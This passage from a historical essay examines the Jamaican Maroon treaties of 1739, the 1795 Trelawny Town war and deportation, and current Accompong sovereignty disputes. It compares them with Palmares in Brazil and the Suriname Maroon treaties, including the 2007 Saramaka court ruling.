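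Many Jamaicans honor Nanny, now a national heroine, for refusing the bargain that Cudjoe and Quao accepted. Sivapragasam calls her refusal a myth and argues that she cooperated once the colony approved her leadership of Moore Town. The land patent supports him in part because it shows that the Crown granted her people land, but by itself it is not evidence that she hunted runaways.

### The cost to people still enslaved

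The colony paid relatively little for peace. The two acts provided for eight white residents at £200 a year each, or £1,600 in total. Suppression had cost about £6,000 a year, based on the £240,000 estimate. Planters whose slaves had joined Cudjoe lost their claims to them, and the act offered no compensation. But planters as a class gained safer estates and more land to settle.

People still enslaved on the plantations lost the most, and they had no part in the negotiations. Before the treaties, a runaway who reached the mountains might find a community to join, but afterwards the Maroons, who knew the mountains best, had promised to send her back. Article 6 let other armed bands accept Cudjoe's terms, but a single runaway could not.

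The colony bought the return of runaways cheaply. The reward under the act was ten shillings for each runaway, and the magistrate who paid it could recover the money from the owner. In the same act, the colony paid owners £40 for each of three enslaved men and £30 for each of two enslaved women, whom it freed for helping its forces against Maroon towns. The reward was between a sixtieth and an eightieth of those prices.

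A December 2025 column in the Jamaica Observer calls the Maroons "more self-gratifying opportunists than liberators" and argues that the treaties strengthened slavery and made the Maroons willing participants in enforcing it. The later history offers some support. Ptak, in *Jamaican Maroons in the Eighteenth Century*, quotes the writer R. C. Dallas, who reported in 1803 that most slaves hated the Maroons. Perkins notes that official returns from 1831 list enslaved people in two Maroon towns. Cultural Survival adds that the treaties hardened existing cultural differences between Maroons and plantation slaves by giving the Maroons legal freedom and their own land.

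The other reading is that Cudjoe accepted the treaty's terms to keep his people alive. Sivapragasam argues that Maroon leaders saw themselves only as protectors of their own towns, never as liberators of all Jamaica's slaves. If so, Cudjoe did not betray a common cause, because he had never joined one. He also refused to hand over people who had only recently reached him, when his own position was desperate.

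Some Maroons reject the claim that Cudjoe agreed to return runaways. *Law and the Maroon State*, in the Jamaica Observer, reports the historian Bev Carey's point that the treaty's clause on returning them departs from Maroon oral tradition. But Guthrie and Sadler both wrote on 18 February, before the treaty existed, that Cudjoe had offered to return runaways. Although they wanted to please the governor, they had little reason to invent a promise that Cudjoe would soon have to keep, so he very probably made it.

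It is harder to judge whether Cudjoe had to agree to this. The colony could hardly have accepted a peace in which Maroon towns kept taking in its workers. It might have accepted one in which the Maroons turned runaways away without hunting them, but there is no sign that anyone proposed this. If the officers' account is right, Cudjoe offered more at the first meeting. That weakens the claim that survival required every term he agreed to, although he could not have known how little the colony would accept.

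### Rights, sovereignty and a sacred charter

Some Maroons today argue that the treaty recognized a sovereign state inside Jamaica. Stephen Vasciannie, a professor of international law at the University of the West Indies, rejects this in *Assessing Accompong assertions* (2025). He argues that the treaty gave the Maroons freedom, land and some powers of punishment, while Britain kept sovereignty, or final authority over the territory. No article transferred territory to a new state or mentioned a change of sovereign. In an earlier Jamaica Observer article, he also argued that the word "treaty" does not prove statehood, since Jamaican political parties have signed peace treaties with each other. Official copies of Cudjoe's agreement were also called "Articles of Agreement" and "Articles of Pacification".

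The text supports him. A sovereign ruler would not need a foreign magistrate's permission to sell ginger, or let a neighboring governor choose his successors. Quao's treaty is more explicit, placing him and all his people "in subjection" to the governor. Cudjoe's treaty uses "subjection" only to describe his followers' relation to him, which may reflect his stronger bargaining position, but his duties to the governor were much the same. Both men obtained self-government in limited matters under the British Crown.

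In a 1979 article, the anthropologist Barbara Kopytoff described the colonial treaty as the Maroons' "sacred charter", the founding act on which their existence as a people rests. Perkins, drawing on her work, explains that Maroons regard the treaties as agreements between equals that no later law can change. They often care little about the exact wording and add terms that fit the meaning they see in the treaties. Many have said, for example, that the treaty freed them from all taxes, though neither text mentions such an exemption.

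The way the two sides made peace helps explain this. According to Maroon tradition, they cut themselves, mixed their blood with rum in a calabash and drank it. A discussion published by the Berkman Klein Center, citing the anthropologist Kenneth Bilby, contrasts the sacred oath that the Maroons swore with the piece of paper that the British took away. This contrast is a little too neat, because by one account the Maroons wanted the paper as well. H. J. Rowe, a former leader of Accompong, wrote in a 1937 letter quoted by Perkins that the Maroons thought the blood would bind the parties only for a time, and asked for "a document forever".

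*From Maroons to dons* (2015) offers a third description, in which the Jamaican state has at times "outsourced" sovereignty by letting armed groups rule particular places. This fits the practical power Cudjoe kept in his own town, but the colony did not give up its legal authority, because it reserved for itself capital trials and the choice of future leaders.

Vasciannie and Kopytoff can both be right, since a document can grant limited rights in law and still be sacred to the people who live by it. The two views conflict over who may change the treaty, because Vasciannie holds that later colonial laws overrode it and Maroons hold that nothing could. The articles promised peace, freedom and land "for ever", and the Maroons had good reason to take those words literally. But an act of the Assembly gave the promises their force in Jamaica's courts, and the planters who sat in the Assembly could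 change that with a later act.

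## Did the Jamaican treaties hold?

The peace with Trelawny Town, Cudjoe's town, lasted 56 years. In 1795 the colony went to war with the town again, and in 1796 it deported almost everyone who lived there. The other Maroon towns stayed at peace with the colony. Four of them still exist: Accompong in the west, and Moore Town, Charles Town and Scott's Hall in the east.

Even where the peace lasted, neither side followed the written terms closely. Colonial officials took over powers that the treaties had left to Maroon leaders. The Maroons fought rebels for the colony but caught fewer runaways than they had promised.

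### How white superintendents gained control

Cudjoe ruled his people after 1739 much as he had before. In 1742, some who were unhappy with the treaty plotted with slaves on nearby plantations, and Cudjoe suppressed the plot himself. A strong Maroon leader was useful to the colony at this stage because he could make his followers keep promises that many of them resented.

The colony gained ground when Maroon leaders quarreled or died. In 1754 Quao tried to overthrow Edward Crawford, who had replaced him as head of a Windward town. The fighting destroyed the town, and Governor Charles Knowles resettled its people at Charles Town and Scott's Hall. When Cudjoe died, around 1764, his brother Accompong, whom the treaty named as his successor, tried to take charge of Trelawny Town. Governor William Lyttelton had a white official, John James, take the town's copy of the treaty from Accompong, give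 it to another Maroon officer and tell Accompong that he commanded only his own town. This broke the treaty's article on succession, but the Maroons could not take the governor to court.

James was a superintendent, an office that grew out of the treaties' requirement that a few white men live in the towns and pass on the governor's orders. Sivapragasam argues that the superintendents usurped the authority of the Maroons' own leaders in all five official towns. The treaties made this fairly easy because they did not limit what a resident white man could do, and they let the governor choose later commanders.

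The Assembly also passed laws about the Maroons without their consent. An act of 1791 combined the earlier laws. It required superintendents to live in the Maroon towns and limited how long Maroons could be away without permission, although Cudjoe's treaty had let his people hunt almost anywhere on the island.

Land caused more trouble. By colonial counts, the Maroon population grew from about 660 in 1749 to about 1,400 in 1788, while planters were taking up land around the towns, which peace had made safe to farm. Sivapragasam found that the colony made concessions to the other towns in the resulting disputes but was reluctant to make any to Trelawny Town. By the 1790s about 640 people lived there on the 1,500 acres that Cudjoe had received, or less than two and a half acres each, and much of the land was steep limestone. In 1792 they petitioned the Assembly for more land because their own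 was worn out, but the Assembly ignored them.

### Fighting rebels and hunting runaways

The colony needed its new Maroon allies most in 1760. That April, enslaved people in the parish of St. Mary rebelled under a leader named Tacky, seized guns and powder from a fort and attacked plantations. Other revolts followed across the island and lasted into 1761. About 60 white people died. Around 500 rebels died in the fighting, by execution or by suicide, and the colony deported about 500 more. Maroons fought alongside the militia and regular troops, and Davy, a Maroon from Scott's Hall, shot and killed Tacky.

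The Maroons' share in defeating the revolt is hard to measure. The Assembly was grateful to them at the time, but the planter and historian Bryan Edwards later accused one Maroon party of claiming rewards for rebels it had not killed. He said its men had cut the ears from corpses left unburied after an earlier fight. Edwards disliked the Maroons and wrote after the colony had gone to war with them, so his story may not be reliable.

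The colonists' use of the name "Maroon" is partly due to this service. Sivapragasam found that before 1760 they called these people "Cudjoe's Negroes" or "rebellious negroes who submitted to terms". The Assembly's journals first refer to "marooned negroes" in 1760, in connection with their help against Tacky.

The Maroons had less success with runaways. Some of their hunts became famous, such as the one in which a party of Windward Maroons killed Jack Mansong, known as Three-Fingered Jack, who had led a band of runaways in the eastern mountains until 1781. But runaways kept forming communities in the forest throughout the century, protected by the same terrain that had once protected the Maroons, and Sivapragasam concludes that the Maroons were often inefficient hunters. The Maroons also had a reason not to be too thorough, because the colony would have needed them less with no runaways left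 to catch, but it is not known whether any of them thought this way.

Some Maroons also held slaves themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their towns remained havens from slavery.

The treaties benefited the planters in 1760, when the Maroons helped defeat the largest revolt the colony had yet seen instead of joining it. Thirty-five years later, the colony attacked the largest Maroon town.

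### How the quarrel of 1795 became a war

The people of Trelawny Town liked John James, their longtime superintendent, but he spent much of his time on his own property. The authorities dismissed him after the act of 1791 tightened the rule on residence. The Maroons did not respect his replacement, Thomas Craskell, and now had a grievance about their superintendent as well as their land.

In July 1795 a court in Montego Bay convicted two Trelawny Town men of stealing pigs and had an enslaved man flog them. Imprisoned slaves jeered as he whipped one of the two, Peter Campbell. The Maroons had been catching runaways and returning them to captivity for half a century. Contemporaries reported that the town objected more to the manner of the punishment than to the sentence. The treaty had made the Maroons free, but the court had two of them whipped in public by a slave, as if they were still enslaved.

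The Maroons ordered Craskell out of town. They told local magistrates that they wanted redress for the flogging, more land and the return of James. The colony could have granted all of this without giving up much, and planters who lived nearby advised the new governor, the Earl of Balcarres, to settle the matter peacefully.

Balcarres had been in Jamaica for only a few months, and he was thinking about the neighboring French colony of Saint-Domingue, where enslaved people had risen in 1791 and British troops were now fighting. He wrongly believed that French revolutionaries had won over Trelawny Town, but he had some reason for alarm. A Maroon town allied with France and joined by slaves from the plantations would have been the worst danger Jamaica had faced since the 1730s. If he waited to find out whether the French were involved, he might lose the chance to strike first.

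He declared martial law and recalled troops who had already sailed for Saint-Domingue. When six of the town's leaders came to present their grievances, his forces took them prisoner. This made further talks much harder, since any Maroon who came to negotiate could now expect to be imprisoned too. Fighting began in mid-August.

### Eight months of fighting

The colony fielded about 5,000 soldiers and militiamen. Trelawny Town had about 150 fighters, and perhaps 350 runaways joined them, leaving them outnumbered by about ten to one. The runaways may have made up most of the Maroon side's force, even though they had good reason to hate the Maroons as slave-catchers.

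In its first months, the war went much as it had in the 1730s. The Maroons killed 65 soldiers in the first two weeks, and the colony could not report a single Maroon death. Colonel William Fitch ignored the advice of his trackers from Accompong and led his men into an ambush that killed 18 people, including two of the trackers. Fitch died in a Maroon ambush. Later skirmishes typically left another eight to twelve people killed or wounded on the British side. Maroon parties also burned sugar estates across western Jamaica.

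| | Colonial side | Trelawny Town and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | About 5,000 soldiers and militia, with help from Accompong | About 150 Maroons and 350 runaways |
| Killed | At least 65, and possibly hundreds | Between about 21 and 32 |

The minimum figure for colonial deaths covers only the opening weeks, and nobody gave a final total. The higher figure for the Maroon side comes from a general's complaint that his forces had killed fewer than 32 Maroons and allies. He had no motive to understate the number his men had killed, so Maroon-side losses were probably small.

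The Maroons could win ambushes for months, but they needed food and water. General George Walpole, who took command after Fitch's death, stopped chasing them through the hills and destroyed their food supplies instead. By the end of the year the dry season had begun, and the Maroons were short of water and ammunition as well. Balcarres then imported about a hundred bloodhounds and their handlers from Cuba, and the Maroons agreed to talk.

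### Walpole's promise

In December 1795 Walpole and the Maroon leaders agreed on terms. The Maroons would beg the King's pardon on their knees, hand over the runaways who had joined them and move to another part of Jamaica. Their one condition for laying down their arms was that the colony would not send them off the island, and Walpole gave his word on it.

Balcarres ratified the agreement but gave the Maroons only three days, until 1 January 1796, to come in and ask for pardon. Families were scattered across rough country, and the last leaders who had come to talk had been imprisoned. Only a few met the deadline. Most surrendered over the following weeks, some as late as mid-March. Balcarres declared that they had broken the agreement, so the colony no longer had to keep its side.

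The law of 1739 had left open who would decide whether the Maroons had broken the treaty. In 1796 Governor Balcarres and the Assembly made that decision themselves and chose to deport the people of Trelawny Town, including those who had surrendered relying on Walpole's promise. Disgusted, Walpole refused a ceremonial sword that the Assembly had voted him, resigned his commission and later protested in the House of Commons without success. Henry Dundas, the minister responsible for the war, backed Balcarres.

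Balcarres had set a deadline that most of the Maroons could hardly meet, and their delay did the colony little harm once the fighting had stopped. His defenders could say that the Maroons had accepted the deadline and missed it. But the colony gained a good deal from finding a breach, because it rid itself of its most dangerous neighbors and recovered their land.

The runaways fared worse. About half surrendered with the Maroons, and the colony executed many of these runaways or sold them as slaves to Cuba. Others stayed in the forest. In 1798 a man named Cuffee founded a new runaway community in the west, which held out against colonial troops and the remaining official Maroons.

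### Nova Scotia and Sierra Leone

In 1796 the colony shipped about 581 people to Nova Scotia. Another 58 remained in Jamaica, where some joined Accompong and others made a living as free people of color. Seventeen of the deportees died on the voyage, and 19 more died in a bitter first winter. Five children were born, and a surgeon counted 550 people in 1797.

The Maroons hated the cold and their poor housing. Led by their chief, Montague James, they asked to go to Sierra Leone, a British settlement in West Africa, and reached Freetown in 1800. Black settlers there had just rebelled against the company that governed them, and the company used the Maroons to put the rebellion down. Britain had deported the Maroons as rebels four years earlier and now found them useful against other rebels, as the planters had.

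After slavery ended in Jamaica in 1838, planters needed workers, and the colony recruited laborers from Sierra Leone. Scores of Trelawny Town Maroons returned with them and settled at Flagstaff, near their old town. One of them was Peter Campbell, whose flogging had set off the war more than forty years before.

### Why the other towns survived

Trelawny Town fought alone. The three Windward towns stayed neutral, and Accompong sided with the colony. Trelawny Town and Accompong, the two Leeward towns, had lived under one leader in 1739, but by 1795 they were killing each other. When Accompong's superintendent sent a Maroon officer, Captain Chambers, to persuade the rebels to surrender, James Palmer, one of the rebel captains, shot him and cut off his head.

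The colony had done a good deal to separate Accompong from Trelawny Town. After Cudjoe's death, Lyttelton gave each town its own commander and superintendent, so no Maroon leader could call out both. The colony had also satisfied Accompong over land but had not answered Trelawny Town's petition, so Accompong had fewer grievances and more to lose from a war. The treaty also obliged Maroons to fight anyone in rebellion. Once Balcarres called the Trelawny Town Maroons rebels, neighbors who helped them would have risked their own treaty rights.

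The Windward towns did not fight for the colony, and neutrality was enough for them to survive. They had a separate treaty, lived at the other end of the island and took no part in the quarrel over the flogging. It probably also helped that Balcarres already had more fighting in the west than he could manage.

If all five towns had fought together, the colony would have faced at least twice as many Maroons in two mountain ranges at once. It might have offered better terms, as it did in 1739, when officials feared that the Leeward and Windward Maroons would unite, or it might have tried to deport everyone. Military skill was not enough to save Trelawny Town, which the colony destroyed even though Cudjoe's people, who lived there, had won the better treaty.

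The surviving towns had less bargaining power after 1796. Before the war the colony had tried to placate them over land, but afterward it took the planters' side, according to Sivapragasam. The Maroons diversified their economy, and their numbers grew steadily while disease ravaged the rest of Jamaica. They also continued to serve the authorities. They helped put down the great slave rebellion of 1831 and 1832, and in 1865, a generation after slavery ended, they captured Paul Bogle, who had led a rising of poor Black Jamaicans at Morant Bay.

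The end of slavery made the promise to return runaways meaningless and removed much of the colony's reason for treating the Maroons as a separate people. In 1842 an act abolished their special legal status and provided for dividing their common land into private plots. The Maroons largely ignored it and kept holding land in common. Their towns have remained distinct communities. In June 2026 Charles Town opened its eighteenth international Maroon conference and festival, according to The Gleaner's *Four days of culture and history at Charles Town Maroon festival* (2026).

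### Accompong's claim to sovereignty today

Since Jamaica became independent in 1962, Maroons who insist on the treaties have dealt with a government that most Jamaicans, including many Maroons, regard as their own. Richard Currie, who became chief of Accompong in 2021, argues that the town is a sovereign state. Global Voices' *The national debate over Jamaican Maroons claim to be a sovereign state* (2022) reports that he has called himself "Head of State of Cockpit Country" and asserted that a sovereign Maroon republic existed before the treaty. Caribbean National Weekly reports that he has also proclaimed the independence of a "State of Cockpit Country", with Accompong as its capital, and declared that nobody may mine there.

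The government's first answer came in January 2022, after it had decided not to fund projects in Accompong. Prime Minister Andrew Holness ruled out letting any other sovereign govern even "one inch of Jamaica" while he was in office. Currie replied that Holness should respect his people's human and indigenous rights, according to The Gleaner's *Currie hits back, touts Maroon sovereignty* (2022).

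That May, the Maroons sued the government and the Jamaica National Heritage Trust. Our Today's *Jamaican Govt hit with historic lawsuit by Accompong Maroons* reports that they asked Jamaica's Supreme Court to declare that they held title to their land, "without prejudice to Maroon sovereignty". They needed this reservation because asking another country's court to confirm their title seems to concede that the court has authority over the land.

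Control of the Cockpit Country is also disputed in practice. In July 2024 residents of Quickstep confronted Forestry Department workers, and the police imposed a 48-hour curfew. *Tension increasing in Cockpit Country* (Jamaica Observer, 2024) reports that Currie insisted the Maroons owned the land and had the right to defend the forest. Yet he has also sought a larger role in Jamaica's institutions. *Chief Currie calls for indigenous representation in Jamaica's move to a republic* (Frater, 2025) reports that he wanted Maroons, Rastafarians and Taíno people to have seats in the talks on replacing the British monarch as head of state. He pointed to the Māori, who have their own representation in New Zealand's parliament.

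The dispute sharpened after Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025. *Tradition Over Troops* (Pommells, 2025) reports that Accompong's council turned down the army's help with reconstruction and chose a civilian recovery effort. Vasciannie responded that the decision to send help rested with the Jamaican state. He also rejected two grounds for sovereignty besides the treaty. The first was the United Nations' 1960 declaration on self-determination, which says that all peoples have that right but also protects the territorial integrity of existing states. Many governments apply it only to colonies ruled from overseas. The second was indigenous status, which he thought would not help the Maroons because Jamaica has not joined the main international convention on indigenous peoples' rights, and even an indigenous people could not break up the state.

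Currie's claim that Maroon sovereignty is older than the treaty avoids part of this argument, because it does not depend on a British grant. But even if the Maroons were sovereign before 1739, Cudjoe signed much of that sovereignty away when he let the governor choose future leaders and accepted colonial courts for serious crimes.

Holness (2026) took a softer line at Accompong's treaty celebration on 6 January 2026. In *Accompong Town Maroon Anniversary Celebration*, he told the crowd that they were "part of the Jamaican sovereignty" and entitled to the state's protection and resources. He described Maroon leadership as a form of community leadership alongside central and local government. He also admitted that the state had neglected such communities for decades, and promised to repair roofs, restore the water supply and improve the sports field.

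He conceded nothing on the legal question, but he did speak of "a collective sovereignty", and Currie welcomed the phrase as an acknowledgment of Maroon sovereignty. In The Gleaner's *From resistance to republic* (2026), Currie accepts the offer of dialogue and agrees that Maroons are Jamaicans, though distinct from what he calls "state Jamaicans", so each man could tell his supporters that the other had moved toward his position.

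Within months the argument had moved inside Accompong. White's *Accompong chief Currie urges calm amid delayed Maroon elections* reports that the town was due to elect a chief in February 2026, but Currie postponed the vote because of hurricane damage. When he rescheduled it for 22 May, two former chiefs, Meredith Rowe and Ferron Williams, called the process unfair and asked the Jamaican government to step in. Williams said the voters' list had taken more than forty years to reach 1,408 names and Currie had added 1,401 in three months. The Gleaner's *Former Maroon chiefs accusing Chief Currie of manipulating upcoming election* (2026) reports that Currie had told voters the election was about freedom and sovereignty.

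Rowe went to Jamaica's Supreme Court, and his lawyers said a judge had halted the election until a hearing on 10 June. Currie and the director of the town's electoral committee said nobody had formally served them with the order, and nominations went ahead on 15 May. IRIE FM's *Accompong Electoral Committee says man who sought injunction from court not qualified* (2026) reports that the director also said Rowe could not stand because Accompong's constitution requires candidates to have lived in or near the town for three years in a row. The two Maroon leaders were now disputing the same office under different laws, with Currie relying on the town's constitution and Rowe on a Jamaican judge.

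## What became of maroon communities elsewhere in the Americas?

Colonial powers elsewhere in the Americas had much the same options as Jamaica's colonists. They could destroy a maroon community by killing, re-enslaving or expelling its people, or they could negotiate a peace. They could contain it by controlling where its people went and whom they dealt with. They could enlist it against runaways, rebels and foreign enemies. Or they could ignore it if it was too small or remote to be worth a war.

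In Politika's *Maroons and their Communities in the Americas*, the anthropologist Richard Price describes the usual treaty between colonists and Maroons. The colonists recognized the Maroons' freedom and territory and made some provision for their economic needs. In return, the Maroons promised to keep the peace and return future runaways. Sometimes one side refused these terms or soon broke them. The best-documented failure was in Brazil, and the longest-lasting successes were in Suriname.

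### Palmares

Palmares was an alliance of Maroon villages, called *mocambos*, in the backlands of Pernambuco, a sugar-growing region of northeastern Brazil. People escaping slavery began founding the villages in the late sixteenth century. Hertzman (2024) writes in *After Palmares* that the alliance held out against the Dutch and the Portuguese for a century.

Contemporary estimates of the population of Palmares ranged from 11,000 to 30,000, according to Cultural Survival. The lowest figure is the easiest to trace, because the traveler Johan Nieuhof put about 6,000 people in one palm forest and 5,000 in another, as Anderson notes in *The Quilombo of Palmares* (1996). Anderson also quotes a Portuguese account from the 1670s that gives the capital, Macaco, more than 1,500 houses and a second town more than 800. That many houses could have held several thousand people, so 11,000 is believable.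 But the account praises the governor whose troops had just beaten Palmares, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Original documents reveal new aspects of the history of Palmares*. The account's author therefore had reason to make the enemy look formidable.

Macaco had a stockade, with iron spikes and hidden pits outside it. Its king had guards and a palace, and people knelt and clapped their hands when they came before him. A Dutch expedition in 1645 reported that an earlier king had anyone who ran away from him pursued and killed. If the report is right, people who had escaped slavery were not free to leave Palmares.

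The Dutch sent repeated expeditions against Palmares while they held Pernambuco, and the Portuguese did the same afterward. Colonial officials also repeatedly offered peace, which historians had largely overlooked until Silvia Lara returned to the archives. Metcalf, who reviewed Lara's books, explains that officials treated the leaders of Palmares as powerful sovereigns and sent them ambassadors. Colonial forces attacked in 1675 and 1677, and by 1678 they had destroyed the main villages, including Macaco. The leader of Palmares then made peace. Most histories call him Ganga Zumba, but Lara argues that the correct name is Gana Zumba, because *gana* means "lord" in the Angolan language Kimbundu and *ganga* means "priest".

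Under the agreement, Gana Zumba's people would obey the colonial government and move to Cucaú, a new village closer to colonial society. The governor gave them land there, let them farm and trade as other Portuguese subjects did, and freed everyone born in Palmares. Gana Zumba had to hand everyone born elsewhere over to slaveholders.

Cudjoe later got better terms than Gana Zumba on the two most important points. He stayed in his own hills and did not have to give up people who had recently joined him, while Gana Zumba gave up his terrain and many of his followers. Price describes the people of Palmares as largely born in Angola, so Gana Zumba's agreement, taken literally, would have returned most of them to slavery.

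Metcalf suggests that Gana Zumba accepted because he had just suffered heavy losses and because the offer resembled agreements that the Portuguese made with African kings. The offer came with ambassadors, gifts and ceremonies that people from Angola would have recognized, and he could expect the Portuguese to honor it.

Only about 400 people followed Gana Zumba to Cucaú, less than 4 percent of Palmares if it still had 11,000 people after the attacks. Others, led by Zumbi, refused the terms of the agreement and withdrew to the Serra da Barriga mountain range. Gana Zumba soon died, perhaps poisoned by rivals from Palmares. Colonial troops then destroyed Cucaú and re-enslaved about 200 of its people. Lara dates the collapse to less than two years after the agreement, though Metcalf's review puts the attack a few years later.

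The Portuguese Crown had confirmed the grant of freedom, so the re-enslavement caused a long legal argument. In 1682 a royal charter recognized the agreement of 1678 and ordered an investigation, but by then Cucaú no longer existed. Opinion in Portugal later turned against such grants. The Jesuit António Vieira was among those who feared that freeing the people of Palmares would undermine slavery, because anyone on a sugar plantation could win freedom by running away. Jamaica's planters later avoided this problem by making Cudjoe return runaways.

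The final campaign against Palmares, which included soldiers from São Paulo under Domingos Jorge Velho, destroyed the base in the Serra da Barriga in 1694. Another troop killed Zumbi the following year. The last *mocambo* held out until 1714. Velho and others sued over their compensation, and officials argued about how to pay soldiers and collect the Crown's fifth, which suggests that they treated captives as booty. If so, the attackers stood to profit from destroying Palmares, unlike the servants in Jamaica's militia.

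Fugitives kept forming settlements in the region after Zumbi's death. The colonists responded by creating a permanent job, the *capitão do mato* (bush captain), to catch runaways before they reached the deep forest.

### The Suriname treaties

Suriname, a Dutch plantation colony on the northern coast of South America, had an even higher ratio of enslaved people to whites than Jamaica. In 1738 it was 25 to 1, according to *From Isolation Towards Integration* (de Groot, 1977). Colonists estimated that another 6,000 people were living as Maroons.

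The Dutch first tried higher bounties and harsher punishments. The reward for catching a runaway rose from 5 florins in 1685 to between 25 and 50 in 1698. In 1717 the colony offered 1,500 florins to anyone who discovered either of two well-known Maroon villages, and after 1721 it could put people to death for running away. The number of runaways kept rising. De Groot also describes a peace made in 1684 with a few hundred Maroons on the Coppename River, who gave the colony no further trouble.

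In 1749 the governor of Suriname opened talks with the Saamaka, one of the largest Maroon groups, using Jamaica's treaty of 1739 as a precedent. The attempt failed, and some Maroons killed three members of the colonial delegation. The colony made peace with the Ndyuka in 1760, the Saamaka in 1762 and the Matawai in 1767. *Maroon Leadership and the Surinamese State* (Pakosie, 1996) puts the Ndyuka and the Saamaka at about 2,500 to 3,000 people each, and the Matawai at about 300.

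The treaty of 1762 survives with the Saamaka's replies to its clauses. The Dutch negotiator, Louis Nepveu, read it aloud in Sranan, a creole language of the colony, because most Saamaka did not know Dutch. Arends and van den Berg publish this version with an English translation in *The Saramaka Peace Treaty in Sranan*. They note that the Saamaka's own language was related to Sranan, but Sranan speakers could not readily understand it.

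The Saamaka had to return everyone who had reached them since peace talks began, and all later runaways, even those who said their masters had mistreated them. They swore that nobody had come since the talks began. The colony would pay up to 50 guilders for each runaway, depending on where the Saamaka caught them. The Saamaka also had to fight for the colony against foreign enemies and other Maroons, including the Ndyuka if the Ndyuka broke their own peace.

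Several clauses kept the Saamaka at a distance. They could not move their villages without the governor's permission. Fifty people a year could bring goods to trading points on the rivers, but no more than ten could go on to Paramaribo, the capital. Visitors to the town had to leave their guns and machetes behind and be indoors by 8 p.m., in case whites mistook them for slaves. The Saamaka asked for a badge to wear at night.

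In other respects they got more autonomy than Cudjoe. They could execute their own people for serious crimes, and they only had to inform the governor when a village captain died or stepped down, whereas Jamaica's governor could eventually choose Cudjoe's successors. But the Dutch demanded four captains' children as hostages, a condition that was not in the Jamaican treaties.

### Tribute and supervision

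The colony also agreed to supply goods that the Maroons could not make, such as guns, gunpowder, iron tools and cloth. Shipments came every three or four years. The Dutch called them presents, while Maroon leaders regarded them as tribute that the colony owed their people, so each side could see itself as the superior party. Suriname.nu's *The Ndjuka (Aukaners) Peace Treaty (1760)* reports that almost every delivery to the Ndyuka ended in a brawl and complaints.

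Because the goods came in installments, Maroons who went back to war would have lost the next shipment. The colony also stationed an official called a postholder with each group to issue travel passes, check that the Maroons were keeping the treaty and gather intelligence. Pakosie, who is Ndyuka, argues that the treaties turned equals into vassals. The Maroons could no longer deal with other groups without the colony's approval, and their need for its goods made it hard to withdraw deeper into the forest.

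The Maroons did not always keep to the peace terms. They resented having to return runaways, and the Ndyuka secretly dealt with groups that had not made peace. In 1805 the Ndyuka sheltered mutineers from the Black Rangers, a force of former slaves the Dutch used to fight Maroons. In return, the mutineers had to guard the river entrance to Ndyuka territory.

### The wars against Boni

The treaties left out a coalition in eastern Suriname led by Boni, whose people became known as the Aluku. Between 1768 and 1777 an army of mercenaries drove them out of the plantation area. The Aluku raided it again in 1789, and colonial troops followed them to the river bordering French Guiana and destroyed their villages.

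The Aluku attacked the Ndyuka, who defeated them in 1792, and Boni died in the fighting the following year. Pakosie argues that the Dutch set the two peoples against each other, and that they would never have chosen to fight. He has an obvious reason to play down his own people's part, but the Saamaka treaty supports his claim about Dutch methods, since it required one Maroon group to fight another on the colony's orders. The Aluku survived, though de Groot notes that they remained under Ndyuka tutelage until 1860.

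During the same wars, the colony's army left the Pamaka and other small Maroon groups alone, though they had no treaty either.

### From treaty peoples to citizens

Until about 1845 the colony preferred to keep the Maroons isolated. Then, as the end of slavery approached, it began encouraging them to settle near the plantations and work. Many had already come to the coast for their own reasons. In the early nineteenth century, Ndyuka men were cutting timber for the colonists. When gold miners poured into the interior in the 1880s, Maroon boatmen gained a near monopoly on river transport because they had suitable canoes and knew the rapids.

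The Maroons remained distinct peoples with their own languages, laws and leaders after slavery ended in Suriname in 1863. In a civil war from 1986 to 1990, after Suriname had become independent from the Netherlands, a few thousand young Maroons fought the national army. A special army unit killed women and children in Ndyuka settlements near the coast, and thousands of people fled to French Guiana. The treaties had nonetheless helped groups of a few thousand survive and grow into large populations. Price counts about 210,000 Suriname Maroons today, including those in French Guiana and the Netherlands.

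### The judgment of 2007

The treaty of 1762 required the Saamaka to stay where their villages were, but it set no boundaries. After independence, Suriname's constitution gave the state ownership of the forest. In the 1990s the government granted logging and mining concessions on land where the Saamaka had lived since the late seventeenth century, and the Saamaka took their case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

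On 28 November 2007, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* that Suriname had violated the Saamaka's right to property (Saramaka is an older spelling). It ordered Suriname to mark out their territory and give them collective title. Suriname also had to pay $675,000 into a community development fund, according to LSE's *"Development" versus human rights* (2018) by Price, who was an expert witness for the Saamaka.

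Suriname carried out the easier orders first. It published the judgment in Dutch in a newspaper and its official gazette, and the court accepted in 2011 that it had met this duty. The court also told Suriname not to let anyone damage the territory without the Saamaka's consent until they received title. But ESCR-Net, a human rights network, reports that the state had continued to grant concessions there and had neither passed the necessary laws nor granted title.

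Nineteen years after the judgment, the Saamaka still have no land title. In April 2024 the government approved a gold-mining concession, nearly half of it on Saamaka land. According to a campaign statement by the Saamaka People (2026), the project went on hold after more than 125 community members met in December 2025 to reject it. Maroons have also had some success in Suriname's own courts. Mongabay's *Landmark ruling in Suriname grants protections to local and Indigenous communities* (2024) reports that a judge halted development on hundreds of thousands of hectares after twelve Indigenous and Maroon groups sued.

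In 2026 a law protecting the places where Indigenous and tribal peoples live came into force in Suriname. The law does not recognize collective ownership, and the government still has to settle the boundaries, according to Times of Suriname's *Grondenrechten inheemsen en tribalen blijven op onderhandelingstafel*. An Indigenous group had objected to the proposed law because it protected only a five-kilometer strip around villages, according to Starnieuws' *Elf jaar na vonnis* (2026). Starnieuws' *Inheemse grondenrechten* (2026) reports that a separate bill on collective rights, introduced in 2021, had not passed by late August 2026.

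Roads, logging and gold mining are reaching further into the forest. *Suriname's Saamaka tribe turns to mapping and documenting in effort to protect* (Grattan, 2026) describes Saamaka patrols using satellite images to find illegal clearings. A presidential adviser told Grattan that the government had stopped granting new gold concessions and was holding talks with Saamaka leaders in October, but Hugo Jabini, a Saamaka leader, said he knew of no such talks. In December, Jabini wrote in *Securing Afro-Descendants' Land Rights Can Protect Latin America's Forests* (2026) that his people still needed legal recognition most.

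The Saamaka had more leverage in 1762 than after they won in court in 2007. The Dutch made peace because they were losing plantations and expeditions in the war, whereas Suriname has been able to delay complying with the ruling without comparable losses.

### Mexico, Colombia, Panama and Ecuador

In Veracruz, Mexico, Maroons led by Yanga sought peace as early as 1608. The Spanish did not agree until 1630, after years of intermittent fighting, when the viceroy and Crown allowed the Maroons to establish a free town, San Lorenzo de los Negros.

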